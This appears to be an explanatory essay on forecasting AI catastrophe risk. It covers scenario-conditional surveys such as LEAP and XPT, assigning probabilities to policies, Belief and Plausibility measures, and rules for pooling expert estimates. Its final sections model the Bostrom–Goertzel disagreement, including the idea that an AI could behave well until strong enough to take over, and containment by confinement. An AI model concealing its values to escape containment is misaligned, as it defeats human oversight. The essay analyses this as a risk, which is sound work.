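Disagreement about what happens in a given scenario accounts for 16.1% of the variance, while disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for 0.3%. Contrary to Cunningham, Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy. The same pattern holds for the survey's other outcomes and for all groups of respondents. For 2050, disagreement within scenarios accounts for 40% of the variance in economists' forecasts of labor force participation and 62% in AI experts' forecasts.

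The 0.3% is small partly because the average economist expects AI to make little difference. The variance from disagreement about scenarios equals the variance in people's probabilities of rapid progress, multiplied by (m_R − m_S)², and the difference between those means is only about one percentage point of growth. So if two economists accept the average view of rapid progress's effects, one who gives it a 20% chance will forecast only 0.13 points more growth than one who gives it 6.7%. If the average economist expected rapid progress to add ten points, this part of the variance would be 100 times as large and would exceed the 16.1%, other things equal. Cunningham's claim could therefore still hold among people who agree that very capable AI would transform the economy.

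Another limitation, which Karger and colleagues mention, is that two economists who assume "rapid progress" may picture different machines, so some of their apparent disagreement about economics may really be about AI. This effect appears to be small, judging from the written explanations. Those who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by imagining faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

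The economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts accounts for by far the largest share of the variation. In LEAP's early surveys, by contrast, Murphy and colleagues found that experts' own uncertainty and the disagreement between them each accounted for about half.

Scenario weights can also change while conditional forecasts stay much the same. LEAP gave its panelists a shorter version of the economic survey in February 2026. The median economist in LEAP gave rapid progress a 20% probability, twice the figure in the original survey, but expected growth of 3.0% in that scenario, close to the original 3.3%. Karger and colleagues can't tell whether opinion had shifted or LEAP's economists already differed from those in the original survey. Either way, readers can apply new weights to the conditional forecasts, which they couldn't do with a single unconditional figure.

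### The total risk of an AI catastrophe

The ninth wave of LEAP, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for experts:

| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the median expert put the risk of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15% by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%.

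The institute's summary gives no risk estimate for moderate progress and no unconditional estimate, so a reader who wants the total risk must supply the moderate-progress estimate and the scenario weights. The table shows the total risk by 2100 under three sets of weights, assuming a moderate-progress estimate between 2% and 10%. The second set comes from LEAP's experts in February 2026, scaled to sum to 100%, and the third is invented.

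| Weights for slow, moderate and rapid | Moderate risk 2% | Moderate risk 5% | Moderate risk 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists (39%, 47%, 14%) | 3.1% | 4.5% | 6.9% |
| LEAP experts (25%, 53%, 21%) | 3.7% | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| Someone who expects rapid progress (10%, 30%, 60%) | 6.8% | 7.7% | 9.2% |

Using the LEAP experts' weights instead of the economists' adds at most about a point to the total. The missing estimate for the moderate scenario can change the total by about four points, because that scenario covers half of all futures. Researchers who ask only about the extreme scenarios get the clearest contrast, but they leave out the estimate that may affect the total most.

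Multiplying one group's weights by another group's risks also leaves out any correlation between weights and risks. Suppose one person gives rapid progress a 40% chance and a 20% risk if it happens, and another gives it a 10% chance and a 2% risk. The average weight times the average risk is 25% × 11% = 2.75%. But multiplying each person's weight by their own risk and then averaging gives (8% + 0.2%) / 2 = 4.1%. If the people who expect rapid progress also consider it more dangerous, all the totals in the table are too low.

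The scenarios also end in 2030, while the forecasts extend to 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert in the previous wave gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, with 2050 as the median date if that happens. The 2% estimate therefore covers many futures in which progress is slow until 2030 and much faster afterwards. This may explain why the rapid-progress estimate is more than 12 times the slow-progress estimate for 2030 but only five times for 2050 and 2100.

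Whatever weights a reader gives the scenarios, the same weights must apply to both risks and benefits. Moving ten percentage points of weight from slow to rapid progress adds 0.8 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe by 2100. It also adds about a year to expected US life expectancy in 2100, because experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's next survey forecast life expectancy ten years higher under rapid progress than under slow progress.

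### Whether policies should have probabilities

Most people can't control the pace of AI progress, so it makes sense to ask how likely each pace is. Forecasters also assign probabilities to policies, even though somebody chooses them. In the ninth wave of LEAP, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would block an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

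An outsider can use a scenario's estimated probability to adjust other forecasts. Oscar does this in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* for AI that surpasses top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI). Forecasters from the Swift Centre gave a 19% chance that governments or companies would deliberately delay such AI by at least a year. Adding their forecasts to a timeline that assumes no such delay makes the median arrival date 7 to 9 months later. The calculation assumes that a delay is equally likely no matter when the AI would otherwise arrive. If governments are more likely to act when progress is alarmingly fast, the adjustment should be larger for early dates than for late ones.

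Climate scientists argued about the same issue 25 years earlier. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 without assigning them probabilities. The scenarios differed in population, economic growth and technology, and none assumed any new climate policy. In its 2001 report, the IPCC used scenarios from this set to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C between 1990 and 2100.

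The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* that this range was of little use to policymakers, who need to know how likely 5.8 °C is. He argued that if the experts declined to give probabilities, people who knew less would make up their own.

Treating every scenario as equally likely makes the answer depend on how many scenarios of each kind there are. Suppose a coastal town has three scenarios, in which the sea rises by 30, 50 and 100 centimeters. The average is 60 centimeters. Adding a second version of the lowest scenario reduces the average to 52.5 centimeters, even though there is no new evidence about the sea.

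Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakićenović, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated experiments and measured frequencies, while emissions depend on social, economic and technological choices that people haven't yet made. They feared that expert probabilities would hide this uncertainty behind false precision.

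Their point about frequencies doesn't defeat the proposal, because Schneider was asking for degrees of belief. Their point about choice is stronger, but how strong depends on who is using the forecast. The coastal town has almost no influence on global emissions. When it decides how high to build a sea wall, it can treat other people's choices much as it treats the weather, and it needs probabilities for both. But governments negotiating a global limit on emissions are choosing between the scenarios, so a probability for each would partly be a forecast of their own decision.

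Two decades later, researchers led by Resources for the Future, an economic research institute in Washington, produced the kind of projection Schneider wanted. Their work, published in 2021 and 2022, gives probability distributions for population, economic growth and emissions up to 2300. They asked experts to estimate emissions both with current climate policies held in place and with policies changing as each expert expected. The main projections use the second set of estimates, so they average over future climate policy.

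The researchers used these projections to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the harm, in dollars, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. The US Environmental Protection Agency also used them for its 2023 estimate. Using the projections is reasonable for a single regulation, such as a limit on truck emissions, because it hardly changes total world emissions. But the reasoning becomes circular if a government uses the estimate to set its whole climate policy. If each extra degree of warming does more harm than the last, expecting strict policies in the future lowers the estimated harm from a ton emitted now, which weakens the case for adopting those policies. The effect is limited for the United States, which emits roughly an eighth of the world's carbon dioxide, but it would be much greater for a body that set emissions for every country.

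### A government forecasting its own choice

Ortiz and Lund's average estimates of the probability that advanced technology turns out well were 65% with low effort and 77% with high effort (licensing and inspections). Suppose the government in their scenarios could bring about high effort by itself, and will do so only if the overall forecast is below 70%.

Suppose a good outcome has a 65% probability without licensing and 77% with it, and the government will introduce licensing only if the overall forecast is below 70%. Forecasters who expect the government to do nothing will say 65%, which leads it to act and makes the forecast wrong. If they expect it to act, they will say 77%, the government will do nothing, and the forecast will again be wrong. The only consistent forecast is exactly 70%, which requires the government to be undecided at that threshold, with about a 42% chance of acting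 (65 + 0.42 × 12 ≈ 70). The separate estimates of 65% and 77% are correct in every case, so the government could decide by comparing them with each other and with the cost of licensing, without an overall forecast.

The betting definition of probability leads to the same conclusion. A minister who saw a 25% chance of signing a law could pay 25 cents for a ticket worth one dollar if the law is signed, and then sign it. The ticket's price wouldn't help the minister decide whether to sign. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi have argued for this reason that people shouldn't assign probabilities to the options they are choosing between.

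Most of what happens by 2050, however, depends on other countries and later governments, whose decisions do need probabilities. Those probabilities may depend on the minister's choice. For example, a rival country might have a 40% chance of adopting similar rules if the minister's country does, and a 10% chance otherwise.

| Chance of a good outcome | Rival adopts rules | Rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
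| Own country adopts rules | 85% | 70% |
| Own country doesn't | 75% | 64% |

With the rules, the chance of a good outcome is 0.40 × 85% + 0.60 × 70% = 76%. Without them, it is 0.10 × 75% + 0.90 × 64% = 65.1%. The rules therefore add about 11 percentage points. If the rival had a 10% chance of adopting rules in either case, the country's own rules would add only 6.4 points. The other 4.5 points come from the country's influence on its rival, and the minister would miss them by using the same weights for both options.

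### Ranges and robust policies

When nobody trusts the weights, the simplest alternative is to report a range. If the risk with moderate progress is between the 2% for slow progress and the 10% for rapid progress, the total risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 must also be in that range, whatever the weights. Even rough limits on the weights narrow this range. If slow and rapid progress were the only scenarios and rapid progress had a 10% to 30% chance, the total would be between 2.8% and 4.4%.

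A government can also look for policies that do reasonably well in every scenario. The table below gives invented chances of a good outcome under three policies. A policy's regret in a scenario is how far it falls short of the best policy for that scenario.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | 90% | 75% | 40% | 40% | 30 points |
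| Inspections | 88% | 78% | 60% | 60% | 10 points |
| Strict licensing | 75% | 74% | 70% | 70% | 15 points |

Strict licensing has the best worst result, so the maximin rule selects it. Inspections have the smallest maximum regret, so the regret rule selects them. Neither rule uses probabilities for the scenarios, but both depend on which scenarios and policies are listed. Under maximin, a single far-fetched disaster scenario can determine the choice. Under the regret rule, adding a policy that nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose someone proposes a ban on advanced AI that has a 95% chance of a good outcome with rapid progress but only 20% in the other two scenarios. The ban's own regret is as high as 70 points, but adding it raises the largest regret to 35 points for inspections and 25 for licensing, so licensing now ranks above inspections.

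Another method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for problems such as climate policy, is to work out how likely a scenario would have to be to change the decision. With the economists' weights, inspections give a 79% chance of a good outcome, no new rules 76% and licensing 74%. If the slow and moderate scenarios keep the same weights relative to each other, licensing overtakes inspections only when rapid progress has at least a 45% chance. People who put that chance at 5% and 40% can therefore support the same policy. If their estimates are on opposite sides of 45%, they know that their disagreement about rapid progress affects the choice of policy.

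Governments sometimes plan for the worst scenarios without saying how likely they are. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, based on a 2025 exercise that the Canadian think tank held with the Privy Council Office, recommends that governments immediately assess and address the most challenging AI scenarios. Part of its reasoning is that these scenarios are becoming more plausible, so the recommendation still depends on a judgment of likelihood. Without that judgment, a government would have no reason to prepare for these scenarios before equally terrible but much less likely ones.

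### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes adding measures that show how much of an estimate comes from evidence and how much from ignorance. Lohn's example is a six-sided die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. A reasonable estimate of the probability of rolling a star might be 1/3, since one of the three visible faces has one. But only one face in six definitely has a star, so the evidence in favor, which Lohn calls Belief, is 1/6. Four faces could have one, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from the three unseen faces.

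For an AI catastrophe, an expert would divide 100% among certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). Then

Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I, and probability = C / (C + N).

Very different states of knowledge can produce the same probability. An expert who claims to have no ignorance, with C = 25% and N = 75%, gives a probability of 25%. An expert who knows almost nothing, with C = 0.1%, N = 0.3% and I = 99.6%, also gives 25%.

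Lohn applies this to the dispute described earlier, in which a worried group put the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 25% and a skeptical group put it at 0.1%. Both groups could have a Belief of 0.05%. The skeptics would then have N = 49.95% and the worried group N = 0.15%, so they would disagree only about the evidence against extinction. Lohn offers this as a mathematical possibility and thinks it more likely that the groups disagreed about the evidence on both sides, but nobody asked them the questions that would settle it.

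The method is harder to use when experts conflict. Suppose two independent experts assign weights of 15% and 20% to a catastrophe. Their combined Belief and Plausibility depend on how they divide the remaining 85% and 80% between no catastrophe and ignorance, and on which rule the analyst uses. The conflict is the total weight on combinations where one expert's weight is on a catastrophe and the other's is on no catastrophe. If neither expert assigns any weight to ignorance, it is 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29. Dempster's rule discards this conflict and scales up the remaining weight, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance.

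| What the remainder represents | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

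The experts' 15% and 20% can therefore lead to a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. Much of that range comes from real differences in what the experts might mean, which asking them directly could clear up. Choosing between the two rules is harder. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce paradoxical results and that experts have less practice with Belief and Plausibility than with probability.

Lohn advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, and also to ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong it is that it won't. The answers would help a government decide whether to act now or fund research first. They would be less useful for setting priorities, because Plausibility is high for anything that nobody understands. A ministry comparing ten obscure risks might find all of them almost fully plausible, which wouldn't help it choose which to work on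 first.

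## Combining estimates across people

The law of total probability determines how one person's estimates for different scenarios must combine, but no such law applies to estimates from different people. In the XPT, for example, the median estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Combining those two medians into a single figure requires choosing a pooling rule, and one common rule gives a result more than 50% higher than another.

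### The main rules

Most people would take the arithmetic mean, which statisticians call linear pooling. If n people give probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and their weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1, the pooled probability is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

With equal weights, the XPT figures give (3% + 0.38%) / 2 = 1.69%.

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order. Surveys of AI experts often report it because a few extreme answers hardly affect it. For two people, it equals the arithmetic mean.

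Logarithmic pooling uses odds, meaning the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 3% is odds of 0.0309, and 0.38% is odds of 0.00381. The rule takes the geometric mean g of everyone's odds o₁ to oₙ, by multiplying them and taking the nth root, and then converts the result back to a probability:

g = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), p = g / (1 + g).

For the XPT figures, g is √(0.0309 × 0.00381) = 0.0109, which is a probability of 1.07%.

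| Two estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% and 50% | 30% | 25% |
| 3% and 0.38% | 1.69% | 1.07% |
| 3% and 0.0038% | 1.50% | 0.11% |
| 25% and 0.1% | 12.6% | 1.8% |

The choice of rule makes a large difference for rare outcomes but little difference near 50%. When one estimate is much lower than the other, the arithmetic mean is about half the higher one, no matter how low the other is. Dividing the superforecasters' 0.38% by 100 lowers the arithmetic mean only from 1.69% to 1.50%, but it lowers the geometric mean of odds about tenfold. In the last row, which uses the estimates of the worried and skeptical groups in the 22-person project on AI risk, the results of the two rules differ by a factor of seven.

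The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean. If one of several sources is right and nobody knows which, the average of their probabilities is the correct estimate. Someone who says 3% may have considered the reasons for saying 0.0038% and rejected them, so a very low estimate shouldn't automatically cancel a higher one. Under logarithmic pooling it can, since a single answer of 0% in a large group makes the geometric mean 0% whatever the others think.

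Readers of the essay discussed a case in which nine people estimate a probability at 1 in 100 million and a tenth estimates it at 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is 1%, and the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million. If the question is whether a lottery ticket will win, 1% is far too high. But the question could instead be whether someone will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. The nine may have guessed from the length of the sequence, while the tenth looked it up and found it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus. A formula that uses only the ten numbers gives the same answer to both questions, so it can't be right for both.

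The arithmetic mean also keeps probabilities consistent across related questions. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) describe two forecasters who both give a 50% chance of no rain. One gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3, and the other gives the reverse. Logarithmic pooling over "rain" and "no rain" leaves the chance of no rain at 50%, but pooling over all three outcomes and scaling the results to sum to 100% raises it to 51.5%. The arithmetic mean gives 50% either way.

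### When new evidence arrives

Suppose the two XPT groups are two people, and both see a warning sign that is ten times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. Bayes' rule multiplies each person's odds by ten, which raises their estimates to 23.6% and 3.7%. An analyst can pool the two people's estimates either before or after this update.

| | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
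|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 13.6% | 14.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 9.8% | 9.8% |

If new evidence multiplies everyone's odds by ten, it also multiplies their geometric mean by ten, so logarithmic pooling gives the same result whether people update before or after their estimates are combined. Statisticians call a rule with this property externally Bayesian. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, point out that without it, someone who controls a piece of evidence could influence the group's estimate by choosing when to disclose it.

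The arithmetic mean fails the test because updating the pooled estimate changes how much each person counts. A theorem by Howard Raiffa, which Elkin and Pettigrew explain, shows that each person's new weight is proportional to their old weight times the probability they gave the evidence. If the warning sign has a 50% chance of appearing when extinction is coming and a 5% chance otherwise, the more worried person gives it a 6.4% chance overall and the other gives it 5.2%, so the weights move from 50:50 to about 55:45.

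Elkin and Pettigrew don't think this is necessarily a fault. In their example, two equally expert racegoers disagree about whether a horse won yesterday, and then a newspaper reports that it did. The one who expected the win has shown better judgment, and arguably deserves more weight on today's race. An externally Bayesian rule with fixed weights doesn't increase that racegoer's weight.

No formula for combining estimates can have every attractive property unless it adopts one person's opinion. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis using Bayesian* (2022) summarizes the conflict between being externally Bayesian and giving the same answer whether analysts pool separate events or their total. It also reports a reply by the statistician Dennis Lindley and others that a pooled probability is nobody's belief, so it needn't behave like one. That reply is persuasive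 when the pooled number is a summary of opinion, but less so when a government means to act on it and revise it as evidence comes in.

### Shared and private evidence

A pooled estimate should sometimes be more extreme than any individual's estimate. Elkin and Pettigrew retell a case by the philosopher David Christensen in which one doctor is 97% confident about a drug dosage and an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident. Learning the colleague's view should make the first doctor more confident, but both kinds of averaging give a figure below 97%.

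How much more confident you should be depends on whether the two doctors used the same evidence. If they read the same chart, their agreement adds little. If they relied on independent tests and would have said 50% without them, the odds multiply (32.3 × 24 = 776), giving a probability of 99.9%. Dietrich and List therefore recommend logarithmic pooling when everyone has the same information, and multiplying when each person's information is private.

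Real groups are usually somewhere in between. Forecasters often allow for this by extremizing, which means pushing the pooled estimate away from 50% by raising its odds to a power a greater than 1. With a = 1.5, for example, 70% becomes 78%. But 50% is a strange starting point for a rare event. A more general version starts from baseline odds b, which represent what everyone would have believed without any private evidence:

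pooled odds = b × (g / b)^a.

The formula gives ordinary logarithmic pooling when a is 1, and the multiplication appropriate for fully private evidence when a is the number of people. The table applies it to estimates of 3% and 0.38%.

| Baseline | a = 1 | a = 1.5 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.07% | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 1.07% | 3.5% | 10.5% |

Extremizing can therefore turn the same two estimates into a reassuring or an alarming combined estimate, depending on the baseline. If the baseline is 0.1%, both people have found reasons to go higher, and if those reasons are independent, the combined estimate should be higher than either. For extinction, nobody knows the right baseline. The XPT's participants also spent months exchanging arguments, so much of their evidence was shared, and it seems safest to extremize very little, with a close to 1.

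A more thorough approach treats each person's stated probability as evidence and updates on it with Bayes' rule. This requires a model of how likely each expert was to give each answer, which is rarely available. *Support for Geometric Pooling* (Baccelli and Stewart, 2023) shows that logarithmic pooling can give the same result under certain assumptions. When people share a prior, linear pooling can do so only in trivial cases.

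### Which rule forecasts best

*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) links each scoring rule to a pooling rule, which gives one way to choose how to combine estimates. Suppose one expert says 10%, another says 50%, and a forecaster copies one of them at random. The forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.53 if the event happens and 0.13 if it doesn't. Stating the arithmetic mean of 30% improves both scores by 0.04, and no other answer guarantees a larger improvement.

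The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under this score, the best answer by the same test is the geometric mean of odds, 25%. If an unlikely event occurs, the logarithmic score penalizes someone who gave it 0.01% twice as heavily as someone who gave it 1%, while the Brier score penalizes them almost equally (0.9998 and 0.9801). Someone who cares about the difference between small and tiny probabilities therefore has reason to prefer logarithmic pooling.

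Most data from real forecasts also favor it. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues compared rules on the forecasts of about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds had a better Brier score than the arithmetic mean or the median, and extremizing improved it further, although the researchers chose the exponent after the outcomes were known. On about 850 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, the average Brier scores were:

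| | All forecasts count equally | Recent forecasts count more |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |

Giving recent forecasts more weight helped more than changing the rule for combining them. Extremizing with an exponent of 2.5 worsened the logarithmic score, but an exponent of 1.5 did better than no extremizing on a set of recent questions.

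One explanation for the success of logarithmic pooling is that better-informed people tend to give more extreme answers. A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who follow the same stream of news but stop at different times. Those who stop later know more, and their estimates are usually closer to 0% or 100%. The geometric mean of odds did better because it gives those estimates more influence.

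That explanation may not hold for extinction. A person who says 0.0001% could know more than one who says 3%, or could just not have thought about it much. The Metaculus and geopolitical questions also resolved fairly soon, and few were about events as rare as extinction.

Over longer periods, sophisticated pooling seems to lose its advantage. Tetlock and colleagues compared simple averaging with a Bayesian method that estimates how much private information forecasters have. With enough forecasters, the Bayesian method was more accurate at 5 and 10 years, but simple averaging was slightly better at 25. They suggest that over 25 years, forecasters differ mostly because of random error, which averaging removes, rather than because each knows something the others don't.

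### Pool first or condition first

Choosing a rule for combining estimates is only part of the problem when people also give conditional estimates. Suppose two experts each estimate the chance of strong policy effort, and the chance of a good outcome with and without it.

| | Chance of strong effort | Good outcome with it | Good outcome without it | Effect of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 80% | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
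| Expert B | 20% | 50% | 10% | 40 points |

Averaging their conditional answers gives 70% with strong effort and 35% without it. The effect is 35 points, halfway between the experts' own estimates.

An analyst could instead average their whole distributions and then condition on effort. Expert A puts the chance of both strong effort and a good outcome at 72% (0.8 × 0.9), and Expert B puts it at 10% (0.2 × 0.5), for an average of 41%. The average chance of strong effort is 50%, so the pooled chance of a good outcome given strong effort is 41 / 50 = 82%. The same calculation without strong effort gives 10 / 50 = 20%. The pooled effect of strong effort is therefore 62 percentage points, far more than either expert believes.

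Raiffa's theorem explains the difference. Expert A thought strong effort four times as likely as Expert B did, so conditioning on strong effort changes the weights on A and B to 80:20, and conditioning on its absence changes them to 20:80. The 82% therefore comes mostly from Expert A, the optimist, and the 20% mostly from Expert B, the pessimist, so the gap between the two figures includes much of the difference between the experts.

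Pooling the distributions first can even create an apparent effect where neither expert sees one. If Expert A gave a good outcome a 90% chance with or without strong effort, and Expert B gave it 50% either way, the pooled figures would still be 82% with strong effort and 58% without it. Pooling first can also make strong effort look slightly harmful when both experts think it adds at least 30 percentage points. If they kept their original answers about outcomes, but Expert A gave strong effort only a 10% chance of happening and Expert B gave it 90%, the pooled chance of a good outcome would be 54% with strong effort and 55% without it.

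This problem has the same structure as the earlier example of the 1,000 worlds, where governments adopted a safety policy mainly in dangerous worlds, except that the confounder here is which expert is right. An outsider who learns that governments have made a strong effort has some evidence that Expert A understands the world better, and could reasonably forecast 82%. A minister who imposes the policy gets no such evidence, so the minister should keep the weights at 50:50 and average the experts' conditional answers. The experts must also have given interventional estimates, or each answer will contain its own confounding.

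Logarithmic pooling gives 75% with strong effort and 29% without it in either order, because it is externally Bayesian. But the resulting effect of 46 points is still larger than either expert's estimate. The ratio of the odds with strong effort to the odds without it does stay within the experts' range, at 6 for Expert A, 9 for Expert B and 7.3 for the pool. A government that measures benefits in percentage points should therefore average the conditional probabilities arithmetically, even if it prefers logarithmic pooling for a single forecast.

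### Whose estimates count

Some analysts prefer to weight experts by performance rather than equally. Roger Cooke's method, which he calls the classical model, begins with test questions from the experts' own field whose answers only the analysts know. Experts usually give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each quantity. If a well-calibrated expert answers 20 questions, about one true value should fall below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and 50th, nine between the 50th and 95th, and one above the 95th.

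The method gives each expert a statistical accuracy score, which is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. The expert's weight is that score multiplied by a measure of how narrow, and therefore informative, their ranges are. Experts whose accuracy score is below a set minimum get no weight.

Suppose that, of 20 true values, two fall below one expert's ranges, two fall above them, and eight fall in each half of the ranges. That expert's accuracy score is 0.62. Another expert has four below, four above and six in each half, for a score of 0.006. Even if the second expert's ranges are twice as informative, the first expert gets about 98% of the weight and the second about 2%. Narrower ranges increase an expert's weight, but they matter mostly among experts who are already well calibrated.

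Researchers still disagree about whether weighting experts by past performance is worthwhile. Hanea, McBride and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, note that researchers agree on the value of structured group elicitation but not on how best to elicit and combine the answers. For AI-caused extinction, the main difficulty is finding relevant test questions, since skill on short-range questions may not carry over to long-range ones. Performance weighting would also do little to settle the dispute in the XPT, since the two sides were about equally accurate on the questions that had resolved by 2025.

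Specialist knowledge doesn't always help either. In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, the specialists' pooled forecasts were better than the generalists' for the spread of nuclear weapons, but slightly worse for changes to national borders. A government can't assume that a panel of specialists will be more accurate without evidence from the same kind of question.

Adding more people helps less than it seems to when their errors are correlated. If every pair of experts has errors with correlation r, then n experts are worth only

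n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 100 experts are worth about 3.3, and no number of further experts would raise that above 3.4. People who read the same papers, work for the same few companies or belong to the same social movement can easily have errors this closely related. A smaller panel from several fields may be more informative than a large one from a single field.

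Averaging also works poorly when some errors are enormous. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) finds that experts' percentage errors on quantities with known answers have very fat tails, so one huge miss can dominate an average. Cooke also finds modest dependence in how close experts' median forecasts come to the truth.

Who agrees to take part can matter more than any of these choices. Suppose 90 people on a panel of 100 say 3% and 10 say 0.38%. The arithmetic mean is 2.7% and the median is 3%. If the group sizes are reversed, the mean falls to 0.6% and the median to 0.38%. The change in the mean is much larger than the change from switching to the geometric mean of odds. When a panel has two camps, the median reflects the larger one. The XPT's organizers did well to publish separate figures for experts and superforecasters, because a combined median would have depended on how many of each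 had stayed until the end.

### Pooling the parts of a model

Analysts can also pool experts' views on the steps leading to an outcome instead of on the outcome itself. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) does this with the views of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who disagree about the danger of AI far more capable than people.

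In the model by Baum and colleagues, a catastrophe requires three failures: people fail to contain the AI, people fail to give it safe goals, and the AI fails to develop safe goals by itself. (The full model has three more conditions, which Baum and colleagues assume are certain to hold.) Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about all three failures. On containment, Bostrom warns that an AI could behave well until it is strong enough to take over, while Goertzel thinks a still-weak AI would reveal its bad values before it learned to hide them. Bostrom thinks giving an AI human values is very hard, and Goertzel thinks it is only somewhat hard. Bostrom also expects an AI to preserve whatever goals it starts with, while Goertzel thinks advanced minds may converge on shared values.

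Baum and colleagues turned these positions into probabilities themselves, and chose weights according to how convincing they found each argument.

| Failure | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | 60% | 50% | 10% | 51% |
| Safe goals from people | 90% | 40% | 30% | 55% |
| Safe goals from the AI itself | 95% | 50% | 90% | 90.5% |
| All three | 51% | 10% | – | 25% |

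Averaging the two estimates for each step with equal weights, then multiplying, gives a pooled risk of 0.55 × 0.65 × 0.725 = 26%. Averaging the two final estimates, 51% and 10%, gives 31%. The first method allows for Bostrom being right about one step and Goertzel about another, while the second assumes that whoever is right about one step is right about all three. Neither assumption is clearly correct, but someone who thinks the three disagreements come from a single deeper one, about how alien an artificial mind would be, should lean toward 31%.

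Baker and Olaleye (2013), in *Combining Experts*, found that pooling experts' estimates of each part before combining the parts gives smaller errors. The advantage was small on average in their simulation, but large enough in real data to affect particular decisions. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, give a principled reason for this order, since some events are basic and others follow from them. Pooling estimates of the basic events allows each expert to be given the most weight where their arguments are strongest, as Baum and colleagues did.

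The 25% estimate deserves little trust, because Baum and colleagues describe its inputs as illustrations. They also list several reasons why it is probably too high, including their assumption that someone is certain to build a self-improving AI. In addition, they assume that either Bostrom or Goertzel is right about each step, when both could be wrong.

### Rival models of the world

Averaging the answers is a poor way to resolve some disagreements. In another of Christensen's examples, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. The average, $44, is almost certainly wrong. Christensen advises giving each answer equal credence instead.

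Bostrom and Goertzel have rival models in this sense, and the models can support different policies. Baum and colleagues consider confinement, or cutting an AI off from the outside world. This makes containment more likely to succeed, but an AI with little human contact may be less likely to learn human values. Suppose confinement lowers the chance of containment failure by 30%, and raises the chance that people fail to give the AI safe goals halfway from its current value to 100%. The overall risk then falls from 51% to 38% with Bostrom's figures, but rises from 10% to about 12% with Goertzel's. A pooled estimate of 25% or 31% would hide this disagreement about whether confinement raises or lowers the risk.

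An alternative is to keep the whole set of estimates. Elkin and Pettigrew show that no single pooled number can satisfy all the properties they consider, including consistency with new evidence, but a group "opinion" made up of everyone's separate probabilities does. Keeping the set also avoids the false effects that come from pooling distributions before conditioning. The drawback is that absurd opinions stay in the set, and anyone who knows how the group works can stretch the range by submitting an extreme answer.

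Defenders of pooling reply that a government must either require confinement or not, and that its choice implies how much weight it gives each model. With the invented effects above, confinement lowers the risk by 13.4 points if Bostrom is right and raises it by 2.25 if Goertzel is. It therefore lowers the average risk unless Goertzel's model has more than an 86% chance of being right. A government that rejects confinement to minimize this risk is acting as if it were at least that confident in Goertzel's model. Even the maximin rule, which would choose confinement, uses only Bostrom's higher estimates and so in effect gives Goertzel's a weight of zero.

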